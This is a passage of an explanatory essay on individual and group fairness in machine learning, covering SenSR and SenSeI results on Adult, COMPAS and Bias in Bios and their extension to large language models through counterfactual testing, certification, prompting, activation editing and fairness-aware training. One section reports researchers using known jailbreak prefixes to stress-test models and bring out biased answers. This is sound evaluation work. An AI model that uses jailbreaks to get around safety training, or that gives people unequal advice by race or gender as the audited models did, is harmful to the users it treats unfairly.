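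Whether Adult's labels are biased in this sense depends on what the model is for. They record what people earned, which is the right standard for estimating actual incomes. But if an employer used the predictions to decide what to offer new staff, the offers would repeat any past underpayment reflected in the labels. Yurochkin and colleagues warn that such models can contribute to differences in pay for the same work.

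### Training on one population, working in another

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020), several of the same researchers studied the effect of a changed population more formally, for a model trained on data in which some groups are underrepresented. Their results concern group fairness, so they apply to SenSR and SenSeI only by analogy.

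The simplest case has two groups and requires equal error rates. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the fair model is wrong about 18% of both. Fairness then helps overall if the majority makes up less than this share of the population where the model will work:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.18}{0.30 - 0.10} = 0.6$$

In training data with 90% from the majority, the fair model has a higher error rate than the ordinary one, 18% compared with 12%. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the fair model's error rate is still 18%, while the ordinary model's is 20%.

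Maity and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS dataset, with four groups defined by gender and race. They trained a logistic regression with a loose or a strict limit on how much error rates could differ between groups, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Test data | Loose limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of groups as in training | 66.8% | 66.0% |
| All four groups equally represented | 63.4% | 65.2% |

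Fair training lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the usual mix of test data but raised it by 1.8 points on the balanced mix, so a developer who tested only on the usual mix would have missed the gain. Maity and colleagues found the same pattern on the Adult dataset.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the model's error rate within each group is the same in both populations and that the best model for the new population is itself fair. Even then, Maity and colleagues construct a case in which enforcing fairness makes the model worse, and they advise practitioners to check whether it helps. They also created the balanced population in their experiment artificially, by discarding defendants from the larger groups. A court would need to know which population it will apply the model to.

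### An old benchmark

Adult is a poor basis for estimating how much accuracy a fair model would lose today. Its records come from a 1994 Census Bureau database, according to *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), and $50,000, the threshold for a high earner, was worth far more then. Only 11% of the women are above that threshold, so the gap for high earners depends on a fairly small group. A lower threshold would produce different gaps and a different trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

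Ding and colleagues introduced a replacement for Adult, usually called New Adult, in *Retiring Adult* (2021). The Adult experiments with SenSR, EXPLORE and SenSeI all came before it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still included the old version alongside the new one, because Adult, COMPAS and German Credit had become the field's de facto benchmarks despite their known problems.

The developers of these methods also produced all the figures for Adult and Bias in Bios. The 2026 experiments by other groups don't settle the question. The setup of Jung, Yu and colleagues' comparison on photographs favoured fixed pairs over SenSeI, and Olson and colleagues' search found too little unfairness to show how much removing it would reduce accuracy.

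The amount of accuracy lost depends on the fairness requirement. In Zhang and Sun's 2025 experiments on Adult, the network lost only 0.1 points of plain accuracy compared with ordinary training, but it only had to keep its answer the same when the gender column changed. SenSR lost 2.6 points with a metric that also ignores some differences correlated with gender. The set-ups differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but treating more people as comparable would be expected to reduce accuracy more.

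### Fair to individuals, unequal between groups

SenSR and SenSeI narrowed the gender and race gaps, though neither method was designed to do so. In the toxic-comment experiment, SenSeI also reduced the spread in accuracy across nine identity groups from 8.1 to 5.2 points. But individual fairness doesn't always narrow gaps between groups.

Suppose everyone in group A has an SAT score of 1,500, everyone in group B has 1,600, and all of them would graduate. A college admits people with probability

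$$\frac{\text{score} - 1400}{300}$$

and the metric is the difference in score divided by 300. Two applicants' chances then never differ by more than their distance, so the model is individually fair. But it admits 33% of group A and 67% of group B. Since everyone would graduate, the true positive rates are also 33% and 67%.

Now suppose the college decides that applicants from group A face obstacles that lower their scores by about 100 points. Under the adjusted metric, a score of 1,500 in group A is comparable to 1,600 in group B. The same model is now unfair to individuals, and any model that is individually fair under the new metric closes the gap completely.

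The adjustment comes from Binns (2019), who argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle. People usually link individual fairness to consistency and group fairness to equality, but someone has to decide which differences count, as Fleisher also argues, and that decision can include a concern for equality. On one common view of equality, people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. A college could act on that judgment either by adjusting its metric or by requiring equal admission rates. Binns thinks that when the two measures disagree, people usually haven't stated what injustice they believe is involved.

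He also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as individuals in a deeper sense. An individually fair model still, in effect, generalises about very small groups, because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, even if a conversation would reveal important differences between them.

Binns is persuasive about the principles, but they are still difficult to apply. A correction of 100 points is an average, so it gives too much to an applicant from group A who had an expensive tutor and too little to one who worked nights. People may also never agree on the size of the correction. However developers choose a metric, they still have to measure the group gaps separately.

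The Adult results fit this account. The metric ignored differences along the direction that best predicts gender, so men and women were closer together under that metric, and treating comparable people alike also narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Narrowing the gap between groups doesn't guarantee consistency either. Adversarial debiasing cut the RMS gender gap by more than half but made the network less consistent than ordinary training on both measures. One way to close a gap is to set a lower cut-off for women, which makes a person's answer depend more directly on the gender column. CoCL, another group method, did poorly on both accuracy and the gender gap in Yurochkin and colleagues' comparison, lowering balanced accuracy to 79.0% and leaving an RMS gap of 0.163.

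### The cost of computing

For each update of the network's weights, SenSeI took 10 search steps on toxic comments, 60 on the biographies and 100 on Adult. Training on Adult took 200,000 updates, and so 20 million search steps, each on a batch of 1,000 people. The search could therefore make training take up to about 100 times as much computation. Yurochkin and Sun don't report running times, but Sinha and colleagues measured a slowdown somewhat smaller than their number of steps would suggest.

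The computation was manageable because the networks were small. For both the biographies and the toxic comments, the search worked only on a small network that used BERT's output. Correcting BERT itself during fair training would have also involved that much larger model in each update.

Logit pairing needs one extra comparison per update, which roughly doubles the computation. On the biographies it reached a consistency of 0.974 against SenSeI's 0.977, so SenSeI's search made predictions consistent for about three more biographies in a thousand, for roughly 30 times the computation. Adult had no logit pairing comparison because Yurochkin and Sun didn't see how to define suitable swaps for census records.

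The search adds computation during training but doesn't slow predictions, because the finished model is an ordinary network that runs as fast as any other of its size. Developers who use the search as an audit have to run it again each time, but they don't have to update the weights.

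## How far does this reach large language models?

In the experiments so far, a language model such as BERT only turned text into numbers for a small classifier. The large language models behind chatbots write an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. They draw each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

For some uses, little has to change. If an employer asks the model to answer only yes or no about a résumé, the quantity

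$$\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

can serve as the raw score, and SenSeI could penalise differences in it as before. It is much harder when the answer is a page of advice. The distance between outputs then has to compare what two texts tell the reader, the search has to range over prompts or over the model's internal activations, and the fair metric has to cover every way a prompt can reveal who is asking.

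### Comparing two pieces of advice

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write $H(Y)$ for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of an answer $Y$. For two comparable prompts $x$ and $x'$, they require

$$p(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y) = h \mid x') \quad \text{for every } h$$

The answers may differ in names, pronouns and wording as long as their content is equally likely to be the same. No program can compute $H$ for text in general, so every practical test uses a cruder substitute.

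One option is to compare the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. Demir and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on this difference, then asked it about the role of a "male change management executive" and a "female" one. The average difference per token was only 0.007, on a scale that runs to 0.69 or 1 depending on the units. Yet the answer about the man covered strategy, training and risk, while the answer about the woman described her as responsible for gender inclusion and women as better listeners. The measure compares the two distributions after the same preceding words, but when the model generates its own answers, a few different words early on can make the rest of the two answers differ widely.

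### Comparable for one question and not for another

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter.

| Label | What the model should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | give the same advice | cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | use the information | notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
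| Agnostic | either | advice before a blind date | 466 |

In a third of the pairs, the swapped word might legitimately change the answer. This is a problem for a metric in SenSR's matrix form, which gives a change the same distance wherever it occurs. If swapping "black" for "white" moves the embedding in the same way in a recipe request and in a question about health risks, the metric can't allow it in one and penalise it in the other. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are also open to dispute. A language model assigned them, following a policy written with domain experts.

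Most users never state their race, but they may reveal it through a name, a dialect or something they mentioned earlier in the conversation. Dialect affects grammar, spelling and word choice throughout a prompt, so no single swap can reproduce it. Demir and colleagues' rule for swapping words in the model's answers turns "she" into "he" and "black" into "white", but doesn't change names or indirect cues.

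### What the current tests measure

Most tests of language models use prepared pairs. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing framework called CAFFE. It starts from 1,508 stereotypes, each stored as a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity for the topic and gay men and straight men for the groups. For each stereotype and each of four kinds of request, GPT-4o mini writes 12 pairs of prompts, for a total of 72,384 pairs. The tester submits the prompts to a model, and CAFFE marks a pair as failed if the similarity of the two answers is below a chosen threshold.

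Parziale and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, LLaMA-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sample of 10,858 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9. When similarity was measured with latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together, the models failed 75%, 93% and 89% of the pairs respectively. With a measure based on BERT, the failure rate was at most about 6% for GPT-4o mini and below 10% for the other two. The models' answers were the same in both cases, so the choice of measure determines whether they look very unfair or mostly fair.

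They chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs. That is a poor reason, since a measure that flagged every pair would be best by that standard. They didn't check how similar two answers to the *same* prompt are, so some of the failures may come from ordinary variation in wording. The failure rate also depends on the threshold. In a later run with question-answering prompts, GPT-4o mini failed on 71% of pairs, but the median similarity was 0.825, so fewer than half would have failed at a threshold of 0.8.

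Some of the paired prompts aren't comparable. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and a good answer to the first question might well discuss things that don't apply to the second. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in meaning isn't always unfair and leave the final judgment to the tester, but they treat higher failure rates as better detection when they compare CAFFE with an older framework, METAL. On toxicity detection, LLaMA-2 failed 94% of CAFFE's tests and about 32% of METAL's, but the two frameworks used different prompts, and Parziale and colleagues did not rerun METAL.

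*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller audit that looks at tone. The researchers asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B for career advice using 30 prompts. They put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each prompt, with eight combinations of age, gender and nationality, and collected one answer per version. They counted words that express caution, such as "might" and "could", and scored how positive each answer sounded. Neither model refused any request.

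GPT-4 used about 22 cautious words in its 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 in its 30 answers to older US-born women ($p = 0.012$). The paper defines its averages as rates per 100 words, but every average in its table is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if the paper had counted words per answer and averaged over 30 answers. LLaMA's answers scored 0.55 for positive tone with older immigrant women and 0.75 with younger immigrant men ($p = 0.047$).

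This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and comparing each pair on four measures makes 112 tests per model. Chance alone would produce five or six p-values below 0.05 on average. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for this, and they call the results exploratory. Even if the difference were real, ten extra cautious words in thirty answers would be small.

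Both studies would have benefited from control pairs that differ in something unrelated to identity. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined models that summarise résumés and models that retrieve suitable applicants. The retrieval models could react about as strongly to non-demographic changes as to changes of race or gender. Such a model is still a problem for applicants, but the cause may be general instability, in which case training it to ignore race alone might not help much.

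All the models in CAFFE's tests and the career audit are much older than today's leading ones. The GPT-4 version dates from early 2024, and LLaMA-2 is older. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about the systems people use now.

### Searching over prompts

A prepared list can miss the prompts on which a model does worst. SenSR's search can't run directly on the prompt, because there is no tiny step from one word to the next. A program can instead propose new wordings and keep those that make the model's answers worse. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) does this for testing, repeatedly rewriting questions to make a target model's answers as biased as possible. Human annotators check the questions that go into a shared benchmark. The rewriting changes the question for every group at once, whereas SenSR starts from one real input and looks for its worst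 counterpart. Each rewritten question is one that someone could actually ask, unlike a point in embedding space.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, take random samples instead. The exact methods that certify small networks can't handle language models, and there are about $10^{10000}$ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens. Their method, LLMCert-B, estimates how often a model's answers are unbiased:

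1. The tester chooses a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and a distribution of prefixes.
2. The program draws a random prefix and puts it before every prompt in the set.
3. The model answers each prompt separately, and a bias detector judges the answers together.
4. After many draws, the program calculates a confidence interval for the probability that the answers are unbiased.

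For example, if 45 of 50 draws give unbiased answers, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 97%. If all 50 do, the lower end is only 93%. The interval is valid however complicated the model is, and the first three steps need no access to its inner workings unless the prefixes are altered embeddings.

Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the average prefix from the chosen distribution, not the worst one. To make the test harder, they also drew prefixes from mixtures of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They found that several such prefixes easily brought out biased answers and larger models weren't consistently fairer. The certificate also depends on the bias detector, just as CAFFE's result depends on its similarity measure. *Lumos* (2025) includes the same kind of check in a more general system for certifying language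 models.

### Writing the rule into the prompt

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Fair Prompting*, tried to make a language model fair through prompting alone, without any training. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from American medical exams. For each question, a program finds the most similar other question by comparing text embeddings, and puts both in one prompt. The prompt tells the model to identify the decisive clinical facts, score each option, and give similar scores to similar cases. If a question appears in several pairs and gets conflicting answers, the model reviews it again.

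Qwen3-14B answered 68% of the questions correctly when it took them one at a time and 84% with this method, a large gain in accuracy of about 200 questions. Wang, Shen and colleagues did not measure whether its answers stayed the same when a patient's sex or race changed, so the result doesn't show that the model became fairer.

It is also doubtful that the fairness rule caused the gain. The new prompt makes several changes, including an instruction to pick out the important facts first and an extra review, and the experiment doesn't test them separately. The three most similar pairs had similarities of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83, so few questions can have had a near-copy whose answer carried over. When a question did have a near-copy, the model had information that a doctor with a single patient would lack.

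The text embeddings are not a fair metric either. They may place two patients far apart because the questions about them are worded differently, or place two patients close together even though one decisive lab value differs. The model also outputs only the letters of its answers, so nobody can check whether its scores satisfied the rule.

Evidence from hiring suggests that instructions alone do not reliably prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple anti-bias prompts stopped working when the context included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Both open and commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed significant biases.

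### Editing the directions inside the model

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy is much closer to SenSR. They used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the model's internal activations that correlate with race and gender. While the model reads an application, a program changes the activations to neutralise those directions. In its simplest form, for a direction $v$ of length 1, such an edit is

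$$a \leftarrow a - (v \cdot a)\,v + c\,v$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and $c$ is a fixed reference value. Afterwards every applicant has the same value along $v$. If one applicant's activations measure 3 along the race direction and another's measure −1, both become $c$, and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

This reduced the differences in interview rates, usually to under 1% and always to under 2.5%, and largely preserved the models' performance. Encouragingly, directions from artificial examples still worked in realistic settings, much as SenSR's baby names also worked for sentences about food.

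The edited directions are a kind of sensitive subspace, but the method uses no worst-case search or retraining. It corresponds to removing the sensitive directions from the data, which on Adult did much less than SenSR for husbands and wives. Information about race that lies outside the edited directions can still affect the decision, as with any linear sensitive subspace. An employer also needs access to the model's activations, which the providers of most commercial models don't give.

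Interview rates are also a group measure, so they can be equal even when some applicants' answers depended on their names. Testing individual fairness would require counting the résumés whose answer changes when only the name is changed.

### Training on pairs

Demir and colleagues go further and change the model's weights. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that mention no people. After this stage, it treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a separate *reward model* scores them according to what people tend to prefer, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

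This made the model more helpful and less fair, partly because of the reward model. When Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both versions of a prompt, the answers scored 0.24 higher on average under the version with a white person. That shift alone does no harm, since training only compares answers to the same prompt. But the gap was 0.33 for answers written for the white version and only 0.15 for answers written for the black version. Apart from the average shift, then, answers scored about 0.09 higher under the prompt they were written for. For gender, this advantage was about 0.15. Training therefore rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race or gender even when the question doesn't call for it.

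Their best remedy adds a penalty on

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward, $y$ and $y'$ are answers to the two prompts, and $\tau$ swaps words such as "she" and "he". Say $x$ mentions a woman and $x'$ a man. If the answers written for her average 10 under her prompt, and the answers written for him average 12 once the pronouns are changed, the first term is 2. Because both averages come from the same prompt, a reward model that scores all answers to women lower doesn't distort the comparison.

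The penalty can still miss differences. If the model advises one person to invest and another to budget, and both answers earn the same reward, the penalty is zero.

In the main experiment, this method got the best scores for equal treatment from three language-model judges, and its general quality was about the same as with ordinary training. However, each judge saw only one answer of a pair, so its score relied on a guess about how the model would have treated the other person. Agreement between the judges was also limited, with a kappa of only 0.26 on prompts where identity shouldn't matter.

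Every version of the training left the model less even-handed on yes-or-no decisions than it was at the start. When Demir and colleagues mixed in prompts where identity does matter, the gap on these decisions ended up as large as after ordinary training. Ordinary training looked harmless on BBQ, a common multiple-choice test, even while the model's written answers were becoming more biased.

This training fixes its pairs in advance, so it is closer to counterfactual logit pairing than to SenSR. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model on worst-case comparable prompts. Compute would be one obstacle, since each of Demir and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on three large GPUs with only one counterpart per prompt. Finding the worst of 20 counterparts would mean generating 320 answers instead of 16.

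For yes-or-no decisions, a search inside the model could avoid most of that writing. A program could search along directions like those of Karvonen and Marks for the shift in activations that most changes the probability of "yes", then penalise that change as SenSeI does. This would also test whether searching along the directions improves on simply neutralising them.
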